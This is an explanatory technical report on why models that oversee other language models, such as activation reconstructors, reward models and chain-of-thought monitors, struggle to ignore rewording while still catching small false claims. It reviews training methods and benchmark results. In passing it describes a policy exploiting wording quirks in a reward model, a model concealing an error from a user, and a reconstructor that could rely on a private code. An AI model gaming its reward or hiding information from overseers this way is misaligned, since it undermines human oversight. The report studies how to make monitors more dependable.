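# Paraphrase invariance and content sensitivity in training explanation models

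## What paraphrase invariance and content sensitivity ask of a model

Language models are hard to inspect from outside, so much of their oversight relies on text: descriptions of what a model is computing, its answers, and the reasoning it writes before answering. There is far more of this text than people can read, so other models read much of it. An *explanation model* is a model that writes or reads natural-language text about another model's state, answer or reasoning to help oversee it.

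*Paraphrase invariance* means that such a model's output stays the same, or nearly so, when someone rewords the text it reads without changing the meaning. *Content sensitivity* means that its output changes when the meaning changes in a way that matters to the task, however few words change. Oversight needs both. A monitor that flags "the model hid the error" should also flag "the model kept the error from the user", or its verdicts will depend on phrasing. It should respond differently to "the model reported the error", or its verdicts won't distinguish concealment from disclosure. However, training for invariance can weaken sensitivity.

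### Three models that read explanations

An *activation reconstructor* takes a short English description of another language model's internal state and estimates the *activation* it describes, which is the vector of numbers that model computes at one layer and one token position while processing text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use the estimate mainly to grade the description, reasoning that a good description should let a second model recover the activation. They also use the reconstructor to steer the model being described. In one case, they take a description of a model planning a rhyme, change "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two vectors to the running model's activation. This can change the model's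 behavior only if the reconstructor gives different vectors for the two descriptions.

A *reward model* takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, higher for better answers. Developers train it on human or AI preferences. In reinforcement learning the number trains another model; as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the reward model fills the place of the environment that returns rewards. Developers also use the number to pick the best of many sampled answers, or to evaluate models at scale. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training maximises

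$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Brittleness is especially costly here, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, point out: the model in training optimises against the reward model, so any accident of wording that the reward model has picked up becomes something to exploit.

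A *chain-of-thought monitor* reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, sometimes along with its actions and final output, and judges whether the model showed a particular behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in its reward or relying on a hint. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties. Many monitors are prompted general-purpose models, but *OwlSight* (2026) trains a dedicated monitor on reasoning traces paired with a "Factor", a written statement of what to look for. Both the reasoning and the statement of what to look for could be reworded. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring as one safeguard alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

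Each of these models is limited by the text it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation, through the reasoning and answer it produces, to the monitor's verdict. Paraphrase invariance and content sensitivity concern the last step, from the reasoning and answer to the verdict. A monitor could fully satisfy both and still reach a wrong verdict because the reasoning left out what drove the answer.

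### Building a natural language autoencoder

The reconstructor is one half of a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). The other half, the *activation verbalizer*, writes the description. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing instructions and a placeholder token. The activation $h$, taken from layer $l$ and scaled by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the verbalizer then writes text $z$ token by token. The reconstructor is cut off after layer $l$. It reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns its state at the last token into the estimate of $h$. The map has to convert one kind of state into another because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, the last-token state comes from a model that has just read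 a prompt containing a description of a different state.

Plain copies train badly. The verbalizer has never met an activation in the place of a word, and it writes nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet up to the cut, and train the verbalizer to go from activation to summary and the reconstructor to go from summary to activation. After that the two train together to minimise

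$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)} \big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as its reward. The customary score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

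which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always predicting the mean activation $\bar h$. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and full training 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective forces the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text in English, but the reconstructor could still rely on false wording as a private code, because it trained together with the verbalizer that writes the text.

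### Two distances between texts

To state the two properties precisely, it helps to measure differences in wording separately from differences in what the texts assert. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines a measure for each. The *surface displacement* of an account $c$ from a true account $c_0$ is the fraction of tokens changed in editing $c_0$ into $c$. The *truth displacement* is how much of what $c_0$ asserted has stopped being true after the edit. The two can vary almost independently.

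| Text | Original words lost | What became false | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about trademark rules | – | – | – |
| The user asks about copyright rules | 1 of 6 | the subject of the question | a different output |
| They want to know how trademarks are regulated | 6 of 6 | nothing | the same output |
| Somebody needs help fixing a kitchen tap | 6 of 6 | everything | a different output |

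The copyright sentence is a *rival*, meaning a fluent false account made by changing one or two claims in a true one. The sentence about regulation is a *paraphrase*, meaning that it and the original entail each other. Even if "trademarks" counts as the same word as "trademark", the paraphrase keeps only one of the original's six words, while the rival keeps five.

Two texts are paraphrases only if each entails the other. "The user asks about rules" makes no false claim, so its truth displacement is zero, but it isn't a paraphrase of the original because it leaves out which rules. In the extreme case, an account such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation and therefore useless for explaining any of them. Denamganaï remarks that a game which rewards any true account, with no further condition, can be won by saying nothing. Invariance therefore applies only to texts that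 convey exactly the same information, and a reader that responds differently to the vague sentence doesn't violate it.

A rival is a contrary of the original claim, not its negation, so both can be false. If the user had asked about patents, for example, the "trademark" and "copyright" sentences would both be wrong. A test built on rivals therefore has to establish separately that the original is true. Swapping words at random is an even worse test of sensitivity. It controls how much the wording changes but not whether the truth changes, because a random substitute may make the claim false, make it nonsensical or leave it no different.

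The definition of sensitivity covers only changes that matter to the task, and form is occasionally part of the task. Wu and colleagues define robustness for a reward model as $RM(x,y) \approx RM(\tilde x, \tilde y)$ when the altered prompt and answer mean the same as the originals. But they note that wrapping an answer in quotation marks is arguably worse style even though it preserves the meaning, so a lower score might be fair. They therefore mostly test a weaker condition, that the *ranking* of two answers stays the same when both are changed in the same way. A similar problem arises for reconstructors, because NLA descriptions sometimes quote the source text. A rewriter that rephrases a quotation alters the content of the description, since the quotation is a claim about which words appeared in the conversation.

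### A reader of meaning satisfies both

Call the model that takes in the text the reader, and write its output as

$$f(c) = g(m(c)) + e(c),$$

where $m(c)$ is the meaning of $c$, the same for all its paraphrases, and $e(c)$ is whatever part of the response comes from form, never larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. Denamganaï uses this decomposition for a listener that scores accounts. Two paraphrases share $g(m(c))$, so their outputs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. A true account and a rival have different meanings, and the true one is sure to score higher whenever

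$$g(m(c_0)) - g(m(c_k)) > 2\varepsilon.$$

Paraphrase invariance limits $e$, while content sensitivity requires $g$ to separate certain meanings by more than differences in form can obscure. The two requirements are logically compatible because they apply to different terms. A reader with $\varepsilon = 0$ and a $g$ that separates those meanings satisfies both perfectly.

A reader can, however, easily meet one requirement without the other. A reader that returns the same output for every text is perfectly invariant. One that returns a new random number for each distinct string responds to every change of meaning, but also to every change of punctuation. We therefore learn little from a high score on only one property. The decomposition into $g$ and $e$ is also a modelling choice. In a real network, the responses to meaning and to form may interact, in which case they can't be cleanly separated.

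### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose instead that the reader responds to wording, so that its output moves by $L$ times the fraction of words changed. Its output then moves by $L/6$ for the false sentence about copyright and by $L$ for the harmless paraphrase. It gets both cases wrong, responding six times as strongly to the paraphrase it should ignore as to the false sentence it should catch.

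This reader can be trained to be more invariant only by lowering $L$. To keep the paraphrase from moving the output by more than 0.06, $L$ has to fall to 0.06, and the false edit then moves the output by 0.01. Raising $L$ again restores the response to the false edit, but also the unwanted response to the paraphrase. Because $L$ controls both responses, any gain in invariance reduces sensitivity in the same proportion. I think the conflict people observe in practice comes from relying on this single parameter, and a reader can avoid it only by acquiring a second one that tracks what the words assert.

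Models learn to follow wording because word overlap is good evidence of shared meaning in almost all text, except in the cases that matter here. Two descriptions of one conversation tend to share names and topics, while descriptions of different conversations share little. Denamganaï makes a similar conjecture about reconstructors. Two accounts that differ in one claim are nearly the same string, so a reconstructor whose output varies smoothly with the string will give them nearly the same vector, whether or not the changed claim is true. This fits the finding that reconstructors can identify which conversation an account describes but mostly miss a single false claim in it.

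Bad paraphrases are another cause. Training requires too many paraphrases to write by hand, so a language model writes them, and it sometimes changes the meaning. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-instruct and acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee of equivalence, though small manual checks looked reasonable. In one of their examples, the original answer reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The paraphrase says that the ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including those three, but drops the claim that they are common. This hardly matters for most purposes, but a reader that trains on many such pairs learns that adding or removing a qualifier doesn't change the meaning.

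Filtering helps to the extent that the filter is sensitive to content. Wu and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between sentence embeddings of the old and new text for some of their test transformations, including back-translation and the deletion of a random word. A similarity threshold can miss the deletion of a "not" if the embeddings reflect wording more than meaning. Denamganaï applies a stricter filter, close to the definition of a paraphrase, in which a judge model must classify the two texts as equivalent and a separate entailment model must find that each entails the other.

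The remaining cause is that training gives little reward for small distinctions. An NLA's loss compares one reconstruction with one activation and never includes a false description for contrast. Under squared error, the best possible reconstruction is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Distinguishing trademark from copyright therefore reduces the loss only to the extent that their average activations differ. If that detail accounts for a thousandth of the variance, a reconstructor that ignores it loses only 0.001 of FVE, and training has much larger errors to reduce. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, which is roughly what one would expect from this objective.

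Reward models have a milder form of the problem. The chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair usually differ in many ways, such as length, tone and completeness, and a model may be able to rank the pair correctly from any one of them. A monitor trained on one label per trace has a similar problem unless its data include traces that differ only in a single decisive step.

### Three training recipes

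The most direct way to train for invariance is an *invariance penalty*, a term in the loss that grows when a model scores a text and its paraphrase differently. For a reward model with target score $s$ and a paraphrased answer $\tilde y$, Wu and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(RM(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde y))^2\big].$$

The left-hand term is the task loss, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. A constant scorer makes the penalty zero, so only the task loss can keep the model sensitive to content. If the paraphrases are sound and $s$ depends only on meaning, both terms are zero for the ideal reader, and a large $\alpha$ does no harm in principle.

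Faulty paraphrases change the sums. Take a scorer that should give the trademark sentence 1 and the copyright sentence 0, and suppose that for every twenty times the labels teach it this, the data once present the two sentences as paraphrases. Calling the scores $a$ and $b$, training minimises

$$(a-1)^2 + b^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{20}(a-b)^2.$$

The solution has a gap $a - b = 1/(1 + \alpha/10)$. With $\alpha = 10$, the default in Wu and colleagues' work, the scores settle at 0.75 and 0.25, half the gap they would have without the penalty. If the faulty pair appeared as often as the labels, the gap would be 1/21. A real network shares its parameters across texts, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, but they show that a modest rate of bad paraphrases can matter when the penalty is heavy.

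Data augmentation, the obvious alternative, trains on the paraphrase with the original's label instead of comparing the two scores. It adds $(RM(x,\tilde y) - s)^2$ to the task loss, which penalizes a constant scorer whenever its score differs from $s$. Paraphrases that change the meaning still harm training because they carry the wrong label.

*Contrastive training* pulls matched examples together and pushes mismatched ones apart. With an anchor $z$, a positive $c^+$ that matches it, negatives $c^-_1, \dots, c^-_K$ that don't, and a matching score $f$, a common form is the hinge loss

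$$\max\Big(0,\; \gamma - f(z, c^+) + \max_k f(z, c^-_k)\Big).$$

The loss is zero once the positive outscores the highest-scoring negative by the margin $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2, the true account scores 0.9, and the negatives are accounts of other conversations, the highest of which scores 0.3. The loss is then zero, so it doesn't train the model to make finer distinctions. Adding the copyright sentence as a negative, with a score of 0.88, raises the loss to 0.18. A negative like this, which shares most surface features with the correct example but requires a different answer, is called a *hard negative*.

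What the model learns to ignore thus depends on the choice of examples. It learns to ignore differences between an anchor and its positives, and to use the differences that set negatives apart. Its treatment of anything that varies in neither place stays as it was after earlier training. Denamganaï makes the same point about signalling games, where the message has to include a detail if distractors differ from the target in that detail alone. This also applies to the preference loss for reward models, which is contrastive, with the chosen answer as the positive and the rejected one as the negative.

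If every positive is a heavy rewording and every negative a one-word edit, a model can succeed by choosing whichever candidate shares *fewer* words with the anchor. It would get the trademark example right without using its meaning. Mixing in lightly reworded positives and heavily reworded negatives removes this shortcut.

*Noise-based training* perturbs inputs or targets at random and requires the model to work anyway. Words don't come in small increments, so the noise usually goes into the vectors that represent them. Let $v$ be the input vector and add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. Expanding the squared loss to second order and averaging over the noise gives

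$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(f(v+\eta) - s)^2\big] \approx (f(v)-s)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(v)\|^2 + \sigma^2 (f(v)-s)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(v),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The last term fades as the model's predictions approach their targets. What remains is the task loss plus a penalty on the gradient, that is, on how steeply the output changes when the input moves a little.

If a rewording moved the input by a small step $\delta$, the invariance penalty on the score difference would be roughly $(\delta \cdot \nabla f)^2$, which flattens the model's response along the direction of the rewording and leaves other directions alone. Gaussian noise flattens the response equally in all directions, including the one from "trademark" to "copyright". Training with noise doesn't require paraphrases, so it avoids their mistakes, but it also provides no information about which changes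 are harmless. How much this harms the model depends on the size of the noise. With noise much smaller than the distance between the two words, a model can be flat around each of them and still change sharply from one to the other. Once the noise is as large as that distance, the model often can't tell which word it received.

Noise can also be added to the activation. Flow-NLA, the method in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), trains descriptions on how well they help a model remove noise from an activation, at many noise levels. The gradient argument doesn't apply here because the text stays free of noise. Ordinary reconstruction rewards the average activation that fits a description, and Flow-NLA aims to make the training signal depend on more than that average.

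## Sentence encoders and fact checkers trained on paraphrases and contradictions

Researchers first measured this conflict in image classifiers. Most early work on their robustness studied image changes that people can't see but that change the classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the opposite failure, in which the picture changes completely but the answer stays the same. They built a classifier whose layers lose no information, so that they could run it backwards. Its last layer holds 1,000 numbers that determine the class and many others that don't affect it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it the same probabilities as the first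 photograph for all 1,000 classes.

This classifier's error rate was close to that of standard networks of the time, and a search by gradient descent produced similar images for an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

### Why one radius can't prevent both errors

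Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this observation into a general argument. Let $O(x)$ be the label people would give an input $x$, and choose a distance measure between inputs. A typical defence trains a classifier $f$ to give the same answer everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Let $x_2$ be the nearest input to $x$ that people would label differently, and let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be its distance from $x$.

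1. If $\varepsilon > \varepsilon^*(x)$, then $x_2$ lies inside the region where $f$ has to be constant. So $f(x_2) = f(x)$, and if $f$ is right about $x$ it must be wrong about $x_2$.
2. If $\varepsilon \le \varepsilon^*(x)$, nothing forces that error. But suppose that another input $x_1$ has the same label as $x$ and lies farther away than $x_2$. The constraint doesn't reach $x_1$, so $f$ may still change its answer there for no good reason.

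No choice of $\varepsilon$ rules out both errors, but only the error at $x_2$ is inevitable. A classifier with a small $\varepsilon$ can still get $x_1$ right if it has learned to do so in some other way.

The argument fails if the distance measure places every input with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

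Word overlap is not such a distance. In the trademark example, the paraphrase changes more words than the false sentence does, so any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the false sentence. The argument does not apply to a model that is constant only across true paraphrases, because true paraphrases have the same meaning by definition. The risk comes from whatever a training method uses as a proxy for meaning.

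*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes handwritten-digit classifiers that round every pixel to black or white before processing the image. The rounding removes most small changes in brightness, so these classifiers are very robust to them. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical once rounded, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

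### The digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to resemble it more closely. One version limited how many pixels could change, and another limited how much any pixel's brightness could change on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

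The program succeeded on 55% of images when it limited the number of pixels it changed, and it changed about 26 pixels on average in the successful cases. When it could change each pixel by at most 0.4, it succeeded on 37%. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand under the same limit and succeeded on 88% of them.

Robust classifiers did badly on the images that had become new digits. Under the 0.4 limit, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51% of them, and one built to resist such changes agreed on 8%. For another robust classifier, a mathematical proof guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would alter its correct answer. On all 100 images that the program altered within this limit, this classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images it agreed with people 12% of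 the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct after any change within the limit.

Classifiers trained for larger radii did steadily worse on these images. A classifier trained to ignore changes of 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, which is outside the radius used in training. This result, which the theorem doesn't predict, suggests that training for invariance can make a model invariant to more changes than the training examples call for.

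These classifiers still scored well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains almost no images that would expose their mistake. Its digits are clean and centred, and none are halfway between a 3 and a 5. The number of bright pixels, for example, can therefore predict the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it would predict 8s poorly in general. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained on rotated and shifted digits, which really do keep their labels, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

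### The same trade-off with synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the trade-off in *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). They trained two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with a method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms during training. SAFER treats words with similar vectors as synonyms, so the models learn to ignore differences between such words. The paper then tested the models with synonym attacks, which succeed if they change the verdict when it should stay the same, and antonym attacks, which succeed if the verdict stays the same after one word is replaced with its opposite.

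| Training of BERT | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T, a conventional adversarial method | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Contrastive, with antonyms as negatives | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but somewhat easier to fool with antonyms. The increase was larger for RoBERTa, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. The contrastive method, which uses synonym versions as positives, resisted both attacks better than ordinary training without reducing accuracy, but its gain on synonyms was less than half of SAFER's.

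In the A2T row, training made the model much more robust to synonym substitutions and left it about as vulnerable to antonym attacks as before. The trade-off appeared only under the more aggressive training. The antonym attacks are also imperfect, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. If a premise says the weather is great and then adds that "we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" may not affect what the premise entails about outdoor activities.

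### Sentence pairs that share their words

Reordering a sentence's words can change its meaning, just as swapping in an antonym can. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) give the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" in *PAWS*, a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but are only sometimes paraphrases.

They wanted to fill a gap in the training data. The Quora Question Pairs corpus, a standard source for training paraphrase detectors, has about 400,000 pairs, but only about 1,000 of them consist of two questions with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on this corpus therefore rewards a model for treating shared words as shared meaning.

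To make pairs that break the rule, Zhang and colleagues tagged the words of a sentence by type and had a language model put the same words back in a new order, keeping only fluent results. Most of these swaps changed the meaning. To make pairs with the same meaning, they translated sentences into German and back. People corrected the swapped sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase.

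BERT trained on the Quora corpus scored 90.5% on Quora's own test and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of those pairs are paraphrases, so it did little better than a model that labels every pair a paraphrase. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data to make the model more sensitive to word order, it scored 85.0% on PAWS and still 90.5% on Quora.

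A model that uses only which words and two-word phrases occur went from 29.0% to 30.0% with the same additional data. BERT had the capacity to represent the difference but lacked the examples to learn it. In terms of the two-parameter picture above, the simpler model had almost no way to represent the difference, so hard negatives couldn't teach it.

The skill carried over only partly to new text. Zhang and colleagues scored another model, DIIN, by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, DIIN scored 46.0 without any PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora pairs, and 92.9 after training on Wikipedia pairs. Anyone who trains a reader with one kind of false statement should therefore test it on other kinds.

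### What to ignore and what to notice in a sentence

A sentence encoder is meant to turn sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. Gao, Yao and Chen's *SimCSE* (2021) trains one by passing each sentence through the network twice with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of internal values, and treating the two slightly different vectors as a positive pair. Other sentences in the same batch are the negatives. Both vectors in a positive pair come from the same words, so the pair can't contain a bad paraphrase. Making positives by replacing 15% of the words with substitutes from a language model produced much worse vectors, presumably because many of the substitutes changed the meaning.

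*DiffCSE* (Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) uses those harmful replacements differently, in a second task added to SimCSE's training. A small language model edits a sentence by filling in randomly masked words. A second network, the discriminator, receives the edited sentence and the vector of the *original*, and has to identify which words are new. It can do this better if the vector preserves details of the original, and the training signal flows back through the vector, so the encoder learns to keep those details. Chuang and colleagues discard the discriminator after training.

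They describe this as *equivariance*. An encoder $f$ is equivariant to a change $T$ if

$$f(T(x)) = T'(f(x)),$$

meaning that changing the sentence changes the vector in a corresponding way $T'$. Invariance is the special case where $T'$ does nothing. SimCSE asks for invariance to dropout, and DiffCSE also asks that word replacements leave a trace.

DiffCSE raised the average rank correlation between an encoder's similarity scores and human ratings from 76.25 to 78.49 across seven benchmarks. On the development set of one benchmark, it scored 84.56 with both training tasks and 82.22 without the task of spotting replacements. Without the contrastive task it scored only 54.48, which suggests that an encoder trained only to spot replacements learns much less about which sentences are similar.

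The effect on individual sentences is less impressive. Given "this is not a problem", SimCSE retrieves "this is a big problem", while DiffCSE retrieves a sentence with roughly the right meaning. Given "i think that is not a bad idea", both wrongly retrieve "i do not think it's a good idea". Across all the closely matched pairs in the collection, DiffCSE puts the right sentence first 78.9% of the time and SimCSE 77.8%. The replacement task rewards an encoder for keeping track of words even when changing them would not make the sentence false.

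A version of SimCSE trained on labelled data targets falsehood more directly. For each premise, the positive is a hypothesis that the premise entails, and the hard negative is one that contradicts it. Adding the hard negatives raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2. The positives are not quite paraphrases, though. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "a man is playing an instrument", so an encoder that learns to treat the two alike learns to disregard the kind of instrument.

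### Entailment models that change their verdict

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested whether entailment models, which seem a natural tool for checking paraphrases, give stable predictions under rewording. They took cases that the entailment model under test had labeled correctly and used a language model to reword each hypothesis. They kept a rewording only if the entailment model predicted that it and the original entailed each other. They then checked whether the model's label for the premise and hypothesis changed across five such rewordings per case.

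At least one of the five rewordings changed a model's label in 12.9% of cases on text like its training data, and in 23.7% on other datasets. A stricter count, which ignores shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral, still gave 6.6% on the familiar text. Two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 rewordings to be equivalent to the originals, so bad paraphrases explain little of this. The models had also classified the rewordings as equivalent to the originals before labeling them differently. Larger models did only slightly better on familiar text and no better on other datasets.

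Newer language models have a similar weakness. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a paraphraser to reword factual questions so that a model which answered correctly now answers wrongly. Because the paraphraser could also do this by changing a question's meaning, they first train it to preserve meaning and only then reward it for causing errors. It succeeds across several model families, and fine-tuning models on its rewordings made them more accurate on paraphrased questions.

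### A fact checker trained on both kinds of pair

*Cross-paraphrastic invariance learning* (CPIL) uses both paraphrases and hard negatives to train a fact checker, which reads a document and a claim and judges whether the document supports the claim. The fact checker is similar to the overseers in this report. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in the conference paper *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended it in the journal article *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*.

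Suppose a document reports that a bridge closed in May for repairs. The claim "the bridge closed in May" is labelled *supported*, and "the bridge closed in March" is labelled *unsupported*. CPIL translates the document and each claim into French, Spanish and Chinese and back, which gives four versions of each example, including the original. Any two versions of the same example form a positive pair. Any version of a supported example forms a negative pair with any version of an unsupported example about the same document. One labelled example yields up to six positive pairs, and two claims with opposite labels yield up to sixteen negative pairs.

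Keeping the document fixed prevents the encoder from separating the claims by topic, but it doesn't guarantee that they are rivals in the sense used here. The unsupported claim might be about the cost of the repairs, for example, and so share few words with the other claim.

The first training stage uses the encoder DeBERTa to turn each document and claim into a single vector. A hinge loss penalizes the model unless positive pairs have a cosine similarity at least 1.5 higher than negative pairs. (The conference paper prints the two similarities in the wrong order, and the journal article corrects this.) The 1.5 margin is large because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Even if two paraphrases have identical vectors, the loss reaches zero only when opposite claims have a similarity of –0.5 or less, so their vectors must point in largely opposite directions, however similar the sentences are.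 The second stage adds a linear classifier and trains the whole model on the original labels.

The journal version also selects new negatives in each round of training. It finds the similarity that 90% of the positive pairs exceed and discards any negative pair at or above that level. Of the negatives it uses, 80% are the most similar ones that remain and the rest are chosen at random. Chen and colleagues discard the very similar pairs because they may reflect a bad translation or a wrong label. That is reasonable, but the discarded pairs are also likely to include a true claim and a rival that differs from it by one word. If the encoder gives the May and March claims nearly the same vector, the rule removes the pair that the encoder would most benefit from training on, at least until other training has moved the two apart.

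### Results on few labels

The labels come from about 16,700 examples that earlier researchers released with a fact checker called FactCG. CPIL trains on 2% or 3% of these examples (roughly 330 or 500) and builds about 7,000 or 12,000 candidate pairs from them. The evaluation uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven fact-checking tasks, and reports the average F1 score across tasks, which combines precision and recall.

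The journal version scores 81.04 with 2% of the labels and 81.60 with 3%. FactCG scores 77.14, and three general-purpose language models from 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, score between 78.20 and 79.29. The count of 330 labels excludes the labelled development examples that Chen and colleagues use to choose a decision threshold for each task. The benchmark has 30,420 development examples, and they choose thresholds this way for every method they compare.

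The ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, are more informative than the average. The table shows the 2% setting, with two of the eleven tasks listed separately.

| Training | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, no pairs | 76.81 | 70.94 | 68.46 |
| Classifier with paraphrases added as extra examples | 77.34 | 78.30 | 69.90 |
| Paraphrase positives, random negatives | 76.15 | 94.71 | 49.22 |
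| Random positives, same-document negatives | 78.77 | 94.61 | 47.02 |
| CPIL without the new selection of negatives | 78.64 | 91.08 | 64.91 |
| Full CPIL | 81.04 | 93.80 | 56.39 |

Replacing same-document negatives with random ones lowers performance by 4.89 points and leaves the model slightly worse than a classifier trained without any pairs. This is probably because both members of a positive pair come from the same document, while the members of a random negative pair usually don't, so an encoder can achieve a low loss by recognising the document and ignoring the claim.

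Neither paper trains the first stage on positives alone. An encoder trained that way could succeed by giving all inputs the same vector. Adding paraphrases to the classifier's training data gains only half a point, though this is a milder test of using paraphrases without special negatives.

*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test with a separate method, CCHD. It trains a classifier with an invariance penalty on back-translated examples, without same-document negatives, and adapts the penalty's weight during training. The penalty alone brings the average to 78.43, against 77.14 for FactCG with the same encoder. Also training the paraphrases to match the true label raises the average to 79.73, while matching the label without the penalty gives only 77.38. With both terms at fixed weights, the average is 77.29,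 so nearly all of the gain depends on adjusting the weights during training. Invariance training helped here without hard negatives, probably because the ordinary labels kept the classifier from collapsing.

### What the averages hide

The score on WiCE fell from 68.46 without pairs to 56.39 with full CPIL. The conference paper singles out WiCE as a task that depends on word senses and correct entities, so it is one of the benchmark's better tests of content sensitivity. The score also fell as contrastive training increased, from 69.20 with 1% of the labels to 64.91 with 2% in the conference version, and to 55.80 with 3% in the journal version. Two other tasks, AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA, account for about four fifths of the net gain over the plain classifier.

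CPIL's poor result seems to come from the contrastive stage, and probably not from paraphrase invariance. CCHD also trains on back-translations, and it scores 70.70 on WiCE. The CPIL variant with random positives, which pulls no paraphrases together, does even worse than full CPIL.

A more worrying possibility is that some of the improvement comes from labelling more claims as supported. Chen and colleagues set each threshold to maximise F1 on supported claims, and when a model's scores carry little information, the best threshold is often one that labels every claim as supported. Doing so would give an F1 of 94.7 on a task where 90% of the claims are supported and 46.2 where 30% are. The variants with random positives or random negatives come close to this pattern, scoring about 95 on AggreFact-CNN and 47 to 49 on WiCE, and full CPIL scores between them and the plain classifier. Measuring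 accuracy on unsupported claims alone would show whether this explanation is right.

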